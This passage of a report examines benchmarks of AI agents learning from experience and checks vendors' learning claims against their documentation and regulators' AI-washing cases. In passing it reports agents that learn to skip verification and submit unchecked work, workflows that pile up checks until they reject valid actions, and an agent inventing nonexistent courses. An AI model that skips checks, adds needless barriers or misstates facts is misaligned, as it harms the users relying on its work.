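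Researchers address this by comparing the agent with a stateless baseline, the same system doing the same tasks without its accumulated experience. Task difficulty and model quality affect both scores, so any difference beyond chance comes from experience.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express this difference as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

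normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an accounts agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, it has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a normalised gain of 25%. A stronger agent that scores 0.80 both ways has a gain of zero, though most companies would prefer it. The gain is negative if experience makes the agent worse. It can also be large when the score barely changes, since going from 0.95 to 0.97 is a gain of 40%. A buyer needs to see both scores as well as the gain.

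### Tests with something to learn

Most benchmarks are a poor way to measure gain, because their tasks have little in common and solving one doesn't help with the next. Asawa and colleagues instead wrote six sequences of tasks. The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure that a model could not know from its training, and experts in each field checked that the work was realistic:

- Software: fix 19 bugs in two open-source projects.
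- Databases: answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database.
- Radio: work out from 90 scans which channels are in use, including those that are silent at the moment.
- Epidemiology: estimate survival with a fictional disease from five studies, each with a different bias.
- Sales: make 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer with three stores, seeing the past year's sales for only one store each time.
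- Poker: play 120 hands against opponents with fixed strategies.

The database sequence resembles the hinge supplier problem. The database contains product reviews under cryptic table and column names, and it stores electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used ÷ 15), and a wrong one scores zero. An agent that needs three queries to find the right table and then answers correctly scores 0.80, while one that already has the table's name from an earlier question might need only one query and score 0.93.

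After question 20 the database changes, as it might when a company upgrades its software. For example, electronics get a second column with updated prices, while the old column remains. An agent that relies on its old notes will keep reading the wrong prices. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to an early mistake even after being told their answers were wrong.

They tested 12 combinations of model and harness, all but one of them five times. The best combination captured about a quarter of the available improvement. It also used the simplest method, which was to keep the full history of the work in the context. The table shows the results for two of the models.

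| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model maintains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
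| Codex, which compacts long histories | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model maintains | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain replay of the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as replay and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 matched replay, and with a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than replay (9.4% against 6.2%). The margins of error are also wide, at ±9.1 points for replay with GPT-5.4. Replay is at least hard to beat, so a company that pays extra for a memory system has reason to ask for a comparison with replay.

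Gains from experience differed greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database task. The best system overall scored nearly the same with and without experience in bug fixing, poker and epidemiology. No system worked out the structure behind the epidemiological studies. The agents seemed to follow spurious correlations, and they received no intermediate scores that could have exposed the mistake.

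These sequences are short, at 12 to 120 tasks, which favours replay. An accounts agent would eventually fill its context and then need to select or condense its history. Asawa and colleagues also tested no system that updates its weights.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared replay with weight updates on the same tasks. The researchers, from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks. The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them, so each score reflects only what the agent had learned from earlier tasks. They then added attempts to the context, used them to train an adapter, or did both. They ran every set of tasks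 in five different orders.

| Tasks | Number | No experience | Best replay method | Same replay with weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in one software project | 22 | 13.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through a set of apps | 21 | 57.7% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing queries to a financial database | 44 | 28.5% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
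| Average of the four sets | 109 | 28.8% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

The best replay method kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones when its share of the context was full. The weight updates used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which reached 37.0% without replay. A form of self-distillation reached 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than no learning.

The last 2.2 points of improvement, which came from adding GRPO to the best replay method, are less certain than the first 20 points. GRPO improved the result in only 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations of task set and order. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives at least 13 heads about 13% of the time. But GRPO also raised the average with all three other replay methods, by as much as 6.3 points.

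With replay, the agent almost stopped looking up documentation in the app tasks, because the past attempts in its context already showed which commands to use. This saves time and does little harm. But the agent also skipped checks that each new task needs. On the database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. In one of the five task orders, it did so in all 16 attempts at the final task, whereas without replay it always ran a query before submitting. Replay led to more correct repairs but also more wrong ones, because fewer attempts ended without an answer.

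One of the app tasks was to split a $119 electricity bill between the user and three roommates. In one attempt with replay alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and finished without checking. With GRPO added, the agent requested the right amount and read the requests back before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 with replay alone.

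Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects habits that replay encourages but the current task does not reward. This is plausible, because attempts with useful checks should succeed more often and score higher, but they did not test it by forcing or forbidding checks. The accounts agent could also learn to skip checks. If its context held 50 paid hinge invoices, the model might infer that totals are in cents and also that it can pay without looking up the order. The company could prevent this by having the harness block any payment that doesn't follow a lookup.

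The experiment used one small model. The agent could attempt each task many times in fresh copies of the environment, and an automatic grader scored the attempts. These conditions are more favorable than those in most workplaces, where a task such as paying a real invoice can't be repeated 16 times to find the best attempt.

### Learning new work and keeping the old

Mirtaheri and colleagues took each set of tasks from a single environment, but a company's work changes more than that. In their study of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Quebec research institute Mila, built four sequences in which the work changes every 50 tasks without warning:

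- Topic: questions about three databases, one after another.
- Workflow: requests with missing details, then complete requests that use the same tools.
- Domain: simulated science experiments, then complete requests, then a database.
- Compound: two databases, then incomplete requests, then complete ones.

The experiments used Gemini 3.6 Flash with ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness. ReasoningBank retrieves notes, GEPA rewrites the instructions, and Meta-Harness can edit the whole harness. After every 50 tasks, the agent was tested on separate tasks from every group in the sequence, including groups it had finished and groups it had not reached yet.

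This lets them measure two properties. Let B be the agent's score on a group before it has learned anything, L its score just after it has worked on that group, and E its score at the end of the sequence. Then:

plasticity = L − B

forgetting = L − E, or zero if the score has not fallen

interference = the average drop below B in tests before the agent reaches the group, counting any rise as zero

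stability = −(interference + forgetting)

Plasticity is how much the agent improves at the work it is currently learning. Stability is zero at best, and becomes more negative the more that learning one kind of work harms the agent's performance on the others. Chen and colleagues average both over the groups.

GEPA's results on the workflow sequence show both learning and forgetting. On incomplete requests, the agent's score rose from 53.8% to 69.3% while it worked on them (a plasticity of 15.5 points), then fell to 56.3% by the end (forgetting of 13.0 points). On complete requests, it rose from 77.3% to 83.8% (a plasticity of 6.5 points), with no interference beforehand. Across the two request types, plasticity averaged 11.0 points and stability −6.5, so the agent finished an average of 4.5 points above where it started.

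Asawa and colleagues define stability and plasticity differently. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, and plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow. By these definitions, GPT-5.4 with full replay had almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same kind of task.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results in percentage points.

| | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
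|---|---|---|---|
| Final gain, topic | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Final gain, workflow | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Final gain, domain | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Final gain, compound | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| **Average final gain** | **+2.5** | **+3.7** | **+1.4** |
| Average plasticity | +3.3 | +6.2 | +2.2 |
| Average stability | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and also did the most damage, because it puts the same instructions into every task. In the topic sequence, its gain on the first database was 7.5 points after the first 50 tasks, 3.5 after the next 50, and −2.0 at the end. Meanwhile, the share of the instructions written for that database fell from 100% to 75% and then 40%. In the domain sequence, GEPA added new sections and kept the old ones word for word, and the agent forgot nothing. But the method doesn't guarantee this, and in the compound sequence GEPA condensed the old advice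 instead.

ReasoningBank did less damage, but it always retrieves the most similar note, even if that note is about something else. Until the agent has worked on a group, every note it retrieves comes from other work. Notes on the first two databases lowered the agent's score on the third by 3.5 points before it had seen any training questions about the third.

Meta-Harness appears stable in the topic and workflow sequences largely because its validation gate rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate, Meta-Harness's stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 on topics and from −0.5 to −5.5 on workflows.

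Chen and colleagues also tried a version of rehearsal by shuffling together the four groups in the compound sequence. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9 because all four kinds of work had to share space in the instructions throughout. ReasoningBank's gain fell slightly, to 2.3 points, and Meta-Harness's rose to 1.9.

The study used only one model, and most groups had only 50 test tasks, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The trade-off between learning and forgetting is more convincing, because it appears in all four sequences and the changes in the instructions and notes help explain it.

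Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, found similar damage in systems that change their workflows, skills, weights or memory, with the largest effect in workflows. They started with a workflow for simple customer service tasks at airlines, shops and telecom companies, and had GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrite it to handle complex ones. The final version solved 41.8% of the simple tasks. A second version, rewritten with reminders of what the original did well, solved 52.8% of the simple tasks and also did better on the complex ones (33.4% against 23.9%).

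The unprotected workflow had accumulated checks. Each one may have prevented a particular failure, but together they rejected valid actions that were slightly unusual. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent had the opposite problem: it checked too little after learning from experience.

The 41.8% and 52.8% figures are both for rewritten workflows, so the 11-point gap between them does not measure how far either fell below the original. The percentages would also fit a test of only 68 simple tasks, in which case the protected version solved eight more. The effects elsewhere were much smaller. Protecting skills or weights raised scores by 0.1 to 2.6 points, and protecting memory cut the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

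### Feedback and a second attempt

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes in newer versions, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a list of known faults for customers. To pass an assignment and reach the next, it must satisfy every item on a checklist of about 27 items.

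Seventeen combinations of model and harness were tested on the benchmark. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one submission each. When it received feedback on a failed submission and could try again, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement from feedback and a second attempt was 5.3 points.

This is not a measure of learning from experience, because a second attempt can help an agent that retains nothing, and in both versions of the test the agents could carry notes from one task to the next. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that isolating the value of retained knowledge would take another run, a stateless baseline with the harness reset before each task.

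The share of tasks still being passed would fall from the first assignment to the fifth even if agents did equally well on each, because an agent must pass every assignment to complete all five. With feedback, the median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and completed all five in 8.3%. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five only 33% of the time. Opus 5 passed 66% of the second assignments it reached, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. These rates show no decline, but they aren't directly comparable, because the harder tasks had already dropped out and the later checklists were longer.

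An AI grader marked the submissions and agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items. If its disagreements were independent, a 27-item checklist would contain at least one about 57% of the time. They probably cluster on particular items, which would lower that figure. But one wrong mark is enough to fail a good submission, so the true pass rates may be somewhat higher than reported.

The benchmark gives better evidence about harnesses. With feedback, six models averaged 28.2% in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw, so a buyer who knows only which model a product contains lacks important information about how well it will perform.

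### Why the gains differ

The normalised scale makes the studies easier to compare, but only roughly, because they define success differently. On this scale, Mirtaheri and colleagues' averages correspond to gains of 29% with replay and 32% with weight updates added, close to the 25.4% in Asawa and colleagues' best result. Chen and colleagues' final gains are only 4% to 10%.

Part of the reason is how closely the earlier tasks resemble the later ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave agents relevant practice in *EmbodiedCLBench*. Before each of 100 difficult tasks in a simulated home, the agents did two simpler tasks that shared some of its elements. Across eight combinations of model and harness, the average success rate was 8% without practice, 35% with a full record of the practice in the context, and 30% with a written summary instead. The rise from 8% to 35% is a normalised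 gain of 29%.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tested their agents at the end on every group of tasks, including groups finished 100 or 150 tasks earlier. GEPA's average gain was 6.2 points when measured just after each group, or about 16% on the normalised scale, compared with 10% at the end. A company should expect something closer to 16% if its agent does one kind of work all year, and 10% if it moves the agent between departments.

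The studies also differed in the feedback they gave agents. Chen and colleagues told their agents only whether they had passed or failed, although GEPA is designed to use written comments. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave their agents 16 scored attempts at a time to learn from, along with details such as how many tests had passed.

The model's starting ability probably also affects how much it gains, but the relationship isn't simple. Qwen3.5-9B began at 28.8%, so it had more obvious mistakes to correct than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which began at 62.0%. But on the database repairs, where Qwen began at 28.5%, replay added only 4.2 points, perhaps because each query had a different fault. More capable models do not necessarily gain more. In Asawa and colleagues' tests with full replay, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

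Agents can also improve quickly at first and then stop improving consistently. In two of the harnesses that Huang and colleagues tested, one practice task raised the success rate from 8–10% to 28–40%, but more practice, up to six tasks, brought no consistent further improvement. After practice, agents chose far fewer impossible actions, so much of the gain may have come from learning how the simulator works, which a single example can show. An accounts agent might likewise improve quickly in its first week, as it learns the layout of the company's database, and very little after that.

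Claude Opus 5 and models from the GPT-5.6 family are among the newest in these experiments. *Continual Learning Exam* is the only one that tested Opus 5, and it had no stateless baseline for it. Huang and colleagues had a baseline for GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 9–12% without its practice record and 16–52% with the full record, depending on the harness. None of the experiments included Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model may make better use of its notes, but it may also do better without them, so its gain could be larger or smaller than those measured here.

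A company can measure how much its own agent gains from experience by running it on a few hundred past invoices, once with its stored notes and once without them. The agent must not have worked on these invoices before, or its notes may contain the answers.

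## What do sellers claim, and what do their products do?

Few buyers can run that comparison before they sign a contract, so most have to rely on what the seller publishes. Marketing pages describe a product's benefits, while documentation and data terms describe how it works, what happens to the customer's data and who is responsible for mistakes. These two kinds of material can differ a lot about learning, even when the same company publishes them a month apart.

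### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers, launched its agent-building platform, Agentforce, in September 2024, according to MarTech's *Salesforce Agentforce*. It announced the platform as a way to build "Autonomous AI Agents that Learn, Adapt, and Take Action". By May 2025, Salesforce's *What Are AI Agents?* included a stronger claim, that agents "continuously learn from each interaction, refining their algorithms". Taken literally, this means an agent that handled a refund badly in the morning could have a better algorithm by the afternoon.

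Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (June 2025) describes a different mechanism, in which Agentforce retrieved information from documents and records that the customer uploaded. Salesforce did not use customers' data to train generative models, and its agreements barred outside model providers from keeping the data or training on it. Such an agent gives better answers after somebody uploads a better returns policy, even if it has never dealt with a customer before.

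Salesforce's article *Toward Self-Improving Agents* (July 2026) gives the clearest account of the limits. Companies often deploy agents "like static applications", and experts improve them by spotting a recurring problem, guessing at a fix and releasing a patch. Agentforce handles more than 11 million calls a day, but the system "can't learn on its own, no matter how many calls you have".

The article argues for automating this work with a loop that measures the agent's performance, diagnoses failures, tries out changes in simulations and keeps the ones that help. The model's weights stay frozen, as they do with GEPA and Meta-Harness. Salesforce considers adaptation through the context ready for production. It says routing, which sends each kind of work to a specialized configuration, has less of a track record, and it still regards workflow rewriting as a research topic. In July it was using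 such loops internally and testing them with selected customers. The article also gives an imaginary example of two teams that launch identical agents, only one of which has the loop. After three months that agent is "dramatically better", but Salesforce gives no measurements for the example.

The claim of autonomy holds up better. According to the FAQ, agents can start and complete a sequence of tasks, and some can act on a user's behalf. The customer sets the topics, the permitted actions and the conditions for handing a conversation to a person, so the same product can have much more autonomy at one company than at another.

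### ServiceNow and Oracle

ServiceNow sells software for running companies' internal services, such as IT support. Zilbershot (2025), a vice president of the company, wrote in *Unlock exponential productivity with ServiceNow AI Agent solutions* that the technology "continuously learns and adapts, improving decision-making and performance over time". A ServiceNow page on autonomous agents also says that, unlike traditional automation, they "adapt and improve over time".

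There is some learning behind this claim. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, reports that a ServiceNow agent can remember preferences and facts from earlier interactions if the customer sets up its memory. The agent stores these as notes, so it can use what it learned in later sessions. But the Index found no benchmark results or third-party tests, so buyers have no public evidence that the notes improve the agent's work.

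*Now Assist AI agents*, part of ServiceNow's product documentation, describes a second kind of learning. Unless a customer opts out, ServiceNow collects the agents' inputs and outputs, along with people's edits to the outputs, and uses them to develop its models and other products. A clerk's correction might therefore contribute to a later model that every customer uses. The documentation also warns that there is no guarantee the product has been trained or tested enough for a particular customer's purpose. It makes the customer responsible for testing the agents and keeping people in charge of their output.

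ServiceNow also promises agents that act autonomously, but several of Zilbershot's examples include a person's approval. In one, an IT agent diagnoses a server fault and drafts a plan, which a support worker approves before the agent carries it out. Another agent, in human resources, checks company policy and then approves or denies employees' requests by itself. The Index rates the finished agents at level 4, where an agent seeks the user's approval to continue, much like the accounts agent with its $10,000 limit.

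At its May 2026 conference, ServiceNow made the more specific claim that its AI specialists resolve 91% of cases without reassignment (Fortune, 2026). That is impressive if "resolve" means that the employee's problem was solved, but less so if it means only that the agent closed the case. Salesforce's article warns that an agent rewarded for closing cases may learn to give shorter, less helpful answers. A single rate also doesn't show whether the agents improved.

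Oracle, which sells databases and business software, makes the most sweeping claim about autonomy. Its *What Are AI Agents?* suggests that a customer can give an agent a goal and leave it to take whatever steps are needed. The claim is about agents in general, so it gives a buyer nothing to check in a particular product.

| Claim | What the documents describe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce: agents learn from each interaction by refining their algorithms | Retrieval from the customer's data, with no training on it; people patch the agents; an automated loop is in testing | Not shown |
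| ServiceNow: the technology continuously learns and adapts | Optional memory; later shared models that draw on customers' data | Met in a weaker sense |
| ServiceNow: performance improves over time | No benchmark results or outside tests in the Index | Not shown |
| Salesforce and ServiceNow: agents act autonomously | Agents carry out several steps within permissions and approvals that the customer configures | Met, to a degree that the customer chooses |
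| Oracle: an agent does what it takes to reach a goal | A general description of agents | Not shown |

A claim that is "not shown" may still be true. A Salesforce customer could build an agent that saves notes, and the notes could help. Sellers can also document learning properly, as Cursor did for Composer when it described its update cycle, release checks and A/B test.

### "Learns from your data" but "never trains on your data"

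Many buyers want an agent that learns their business but fear that their data will end up in a model competitors also use. Sellers often promise both learning and data protection. Salesforce, for example, promises customers on a training page that their data never trains "outside models", and advertises agents that learn from every interaction.

Both promises can be true, because an agent can learn without changing a model's weights. Suppose the accounts agent saves the note "quotes in cents" in a store that only its own company can access, and after each response the model's provider deletes the text it received. The agent has learned from the company's data, but no model has trained on it. The same is true if a program rewrites the agent's private instructions each week in response to its mistakes.

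If an agent only retrieves data, "has access to your data" describes it more accurately than "learns from your data." The agent can look up whatever the company has uploaded, but its own work isn't added to that data unless somebody arranges for it. If a clerk corrects the agent's mistake and nobody records the correction, the agent can repeat the mistake the next day.

In all these arrangements, the agent learns mostly facts and written advice. Its underlying ability to read a badly scanned invoice improves only when the vendor switches to a better model, and the customer's data does not contribute to that improvement.

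A seller could also train a private adapter, a small set of added weights, on one customer's data. It could then truthfully say that the data never trains its shared model, but not that the data never trains any model. This matters to a customer who may later want something deleted, because removing it from weights is much harder than removing it from notes.

Salesforce's promise about outside models doesn't cover what the company does with its own. According to the FAQ, as of June 2025 Salesforce did not "currently" train its generative models on customer data, and customers would have to opt in if that changed. ServiceNow uses customer data for its shared models unless the customer opts out, and the opt-out applies to future data collection. Customers who opt out can still use the agent's memory.

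Two Salesforce pages also give conflicting descriptions of data protection. The training page describes a masking step that replaces credit card numbers, addresses and other personal details with placeholders before the text reaches a language model. But the FAQ states that the company had disabled masking for Agentforce to improve the agents' performance and accuracy. Salesforce may have changed this since, so a buyer has to ask which description applies now.

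### How many agents are genuine?

Salesforce and ServiceNow do sell agents, even if their claims about learning go too far. Agent washing is a more basic problem, in which the product is not an agent at all. The advisory firm Gartner (2025) defined it as rebranding existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and scripted process tools, that lack "substantial agentic capabilities". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real". News outlets such as Cyprus Mail (2025) repeated the estimate.

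If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 6.5% of these companies were genuine. But Gartner does not explain its method in the announcement, including how many companies its analysts examined or what they counted as substantial. A company with one true agent and ten relabelled chatbots might have passed or failed. Gartner also sells advice on choosing technology, and it uses the announcement to direct clients to a report on avoiding failure with agentic AI. The estimate may still be roughly right, but it is better treated as an opinion from people who see many products than as a measurement.

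It is also an opinion from June 2025, when Gartner argued that models were not mature enough to achieve complex business goals on their own. Developers have released much more capable models since. Even in that announcement, Gartner predicted that a third of business software would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024, though it also expected more than 40% of agentic AI projects to be canceled by the end of 2027.

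In May 2026, Gartner (2026) issued a narrower warning about supply chain planning, which involves forecasting demand and deciding what to make, store and ship. According to its analyst Jan Snoeckx, most "agentic" features in this software interpret users' questions, make recommendations and hold conversations, which makes the software easier to use but doesn't change how companies reach decisions. Snoeckx defined true autonomous planning as generating plans, choosing the best one and carrying it out without a person. Snoeckx said vendors who promise that before 2027 are overstating what is possible.

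This warning is more useful than the 2025 estimate because a buyer can check a product against it. But the standard is about autonomy, so a planning product in which a model chooses its own searches and calculations and then waits for a manager's approval would fail Snoeckx's test even though it is an agent. Gartner itself recommends current agents for frequent planning tasks of medium complexity where mistakes have minor consequences.

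### What people could do with two marketed agents

Even a genuine agent may not do what its advertising leads people to expect. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University collected sellers' claims and then watched people try to use the products. They gathered 102 products marketed as AI agents to general users and sorted the advertised uses into three groups. "Orchestration" agents operate other software for the user, "creation" agents produce things like slides and websites, and "insight" agents do research and make recommendations. They included anything sold as an agent, whether or not it worked like one, so their collection can't be used to confirm or refute Gartner's estimate.

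For the usability test, the researchers chose two products that were clearly agents, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Operator and a general-purpose agent called Manus. (OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT agent.) The 31 participants mostly used chatbots often but had never used an agent. Each had an hour to attempt two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple enough for the agents.

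Participants rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that gives scores from 0 to 100:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each average comes from only 9 to 13 people, and the difference on the $2,000 task could easily be due to chance. Manus produced richer results, especially slides, but overwhelmed users with progress reports. Operator was more concise but stalled more often when it had to use a website.

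These are good scores, and participants generally completed their tasks. Yet 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator usually froze without an error message when this happened. Some people blamed their own computer's settings, and one did not realize that anything had failed. Customer satisfaction is fairly weak evidence that a product works, because people can rate an agent highly while misunderstanding what it did. Novelty may also have raised the scores.

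Shome and colleagues identified five barriers:

- People did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to give, so writing the first request felt like a gamble.
- The agents expected trust before earning it, for example by asking people to sign in to their accounts.
- People wanted different amounts of involvement, and had trouble pausing an agent or getting it to make a small change.
- The agents produced too much text to follow, while people struggled to put their own preferences into words.
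- The agents often failed to recognize that they were stuck or wrong. Manus recommended courses that did not exist to one participant.

Both products chose their own steps and used tools in a loop, so agent washing can't explain these problems. A lack of adaptation may explain some of them. One participant asked for slides about bats and received a series of photographs with hardly any text, as if the speaker were already an expert. Shome and colleagues recommend that agents keep a short profile of each user's preferences. Their study used hour-long sessions, so it could not test whether such a profile would help over several months. It also did not compare the agents with a chatbot or with doing the tasks by hand.

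### The 95% figure

Sellers who promise learning can also cite MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which concluded that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organizations were "getting zero return". It attributed the poor results to a "learning gap", meaning that most systems did not retain feedback or adapt to their context. According to PPC Land, the researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

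The 95% figure is used for different things. In the report's summary, it is the share of organizations with no return. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage in which 5% of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value" and the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025) covered the findings for Fortune in *MIT report*, under a headline that 95% of pilots "are failing". But a company might be happy with a pilot that saves every accounts clerk half an hour a day, even though it may have no measurable effect on profit. And if a pilot has to earn millions to be in the 5%, one that earns half a million dollars would not be included.

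The sample is also too small and too selective for such a precise figure. People who attend industry conferences are not a random sample of managers, and 5% of 52 organizations is two or three. Descriptions of the sample vary too. The front page of the website OIC, which prominently displays the 95% figure, attributes it to 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. The same page cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people in which 61% of organizations reported no effect from AI on their overall operating profit. The McKinsey question was different, but the gap between 61% and 95% shows how much the result depends on the question and the sample.

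The claim that forgetting caused the failures has weaker support than the figure. Interviews and surveys can show that managers are frustrated with tools that forget what they are told. Showing that forgetting caused the failures would require comparing similar projects with and without learning, as researchers do with a stateless baseline. Projects may also fail because of poor data, high costs or the wrong choice of task. The researchers also had a professional interest in the answer, because their project, NANDA, works on agents. Think Digital's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) notes that the name stands for Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture.

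Companies still use the figure in their marketing. OIC's front page quotes the claim that generic tools "don't learn from or adapt to workflows", and Serokell, the software company behind *Beyond the Hype*, bases a blog post on the 95%. A seller could easily go on to tell customers that their last project failed because the tool could not learn, and that a new one will succeed because it can. Even if the report were right about why earlier projects failed, the seller would still have to show that the new product learns.

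### Legal action

Two US agencies have brought most of the cases described here. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, including small businesses. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted 12 FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and August 2025.

The SEC case closest to the claim "learns from your data" involved the investment adviser Delphia. Intelligize's *SEC Dings Investment Advisors for AI Washing; Are Public Companies Next?* reports that Delphia claimed its AI could use clients' data to predict which companies and trends were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia and a second adviser, Global Predictions, had advertised using AI in ways that they did not, according to a statement by the SEC's chair quoted in White & Case's *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC's Ongoing Efforts to Hold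 Companies Accountable*. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations* reports fines of $225,000 for Delphia and $400,000 for the two together.

Air AI is the closest case to agent washing. The company advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff and earn its buyers large sums, according to FTC (2025). But buyers had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask, which made the product "nearly impossible to use", according to the complaint that DLA Piper quotes. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000. In March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment. The operators have to pay only $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount, and they are banned from selling business opportunities.

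The table adds cases from *What Is Operation AI Comply?*, an overview in the trade publication Everything PR News, and the Presto Automation case from the website State of AI. Several companies settled, so some entries in the middle column are allegations that no court has tested.

| Company and agency | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC | AI uses clients' data to predict successful companies | The company was not using AI in this way | $225,000 fine |
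| Presto Automation, SEC, January 2025 | AI takes restaurant orders by voice | Another company owned the AI, and people had to step in far more often than investors had reason to think | No fine; compliance reports |
| DoNotPay, FTC, January 2025 | A "robot lawyer" | The company never tested it against a human lawyer's work | $193,000 |
| Workado, FTC, August 2025 | Detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general text | Must have evidence for future claims |
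| Growth Cave, FTC, January 2026 | AI software automates nearly all the work of setting up an online course | A deceptive business scheme that cost consumers nearly $50 million | Judgments of $48.6 million, partly suspended; bans |
| Air AI, FTC, March 2026 | AI replaces customer service staff and earns buyers money | Buyers had to script the answers, and often did not earn the promised profits | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable; bans |

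The largest judgments involved promises about earnings, while false claims about what the AI could do led to much smaller penalties or none. The SEC has also brought cases over money raised from investors. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), it accuses the founder of the startup Nate of raising more than $42 million with false statements about the company's use of AI. In August 2026, the SEC announced a settled case against an AI startup in *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). That case concerned the startup's projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, not the abilities of its software.

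The FTC narrowed its enforcement in one respect in December 2025, when it withdrew an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The commissioners no longer thought that a company broke the law just because customers could misuse its product. The FTC still acts against companies that misdescribe their own products, as its two settlements of 2026 show. In October 2026, the SEC's head of enforcement said the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

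Claims about learning will probably be harder to challenge than most of these. Nisli (2026), writing about the Nate case in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the founder's claims were specific and included numbers. When a company exaggerates something real instead of inventing it, marketing is much harder to tell from fraud. Anyone can test a claim of 98% accuracy, but a company might be able to defend "continuously learns" by pointing to a single saved preference. Buyers therefore can't assume a regulator has checked the claim.

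### Questions for a seller

The five questions about adaptation (what changes, how soon, for how long, for whom and who checks it) help a buyer find out what a seller means by learning. A further six ask for evidence:

1. Can you correct the agent now, close the session, and show us that it handles a similar but new case better?
2. How well does the same agent do on the same tasks without its accumulated experience?
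3. Did you change the model, instructions or tools during the period when performance improved?
4. Does the agent still learn if we refuse to let you train on our data, and where does it keep what it learns?
5. Which part of the documentation or contract describes this learning, and does it apply to the version we are buying?
6. Can we read, correct and delete what the agent has learned, and take it with us if we leave?

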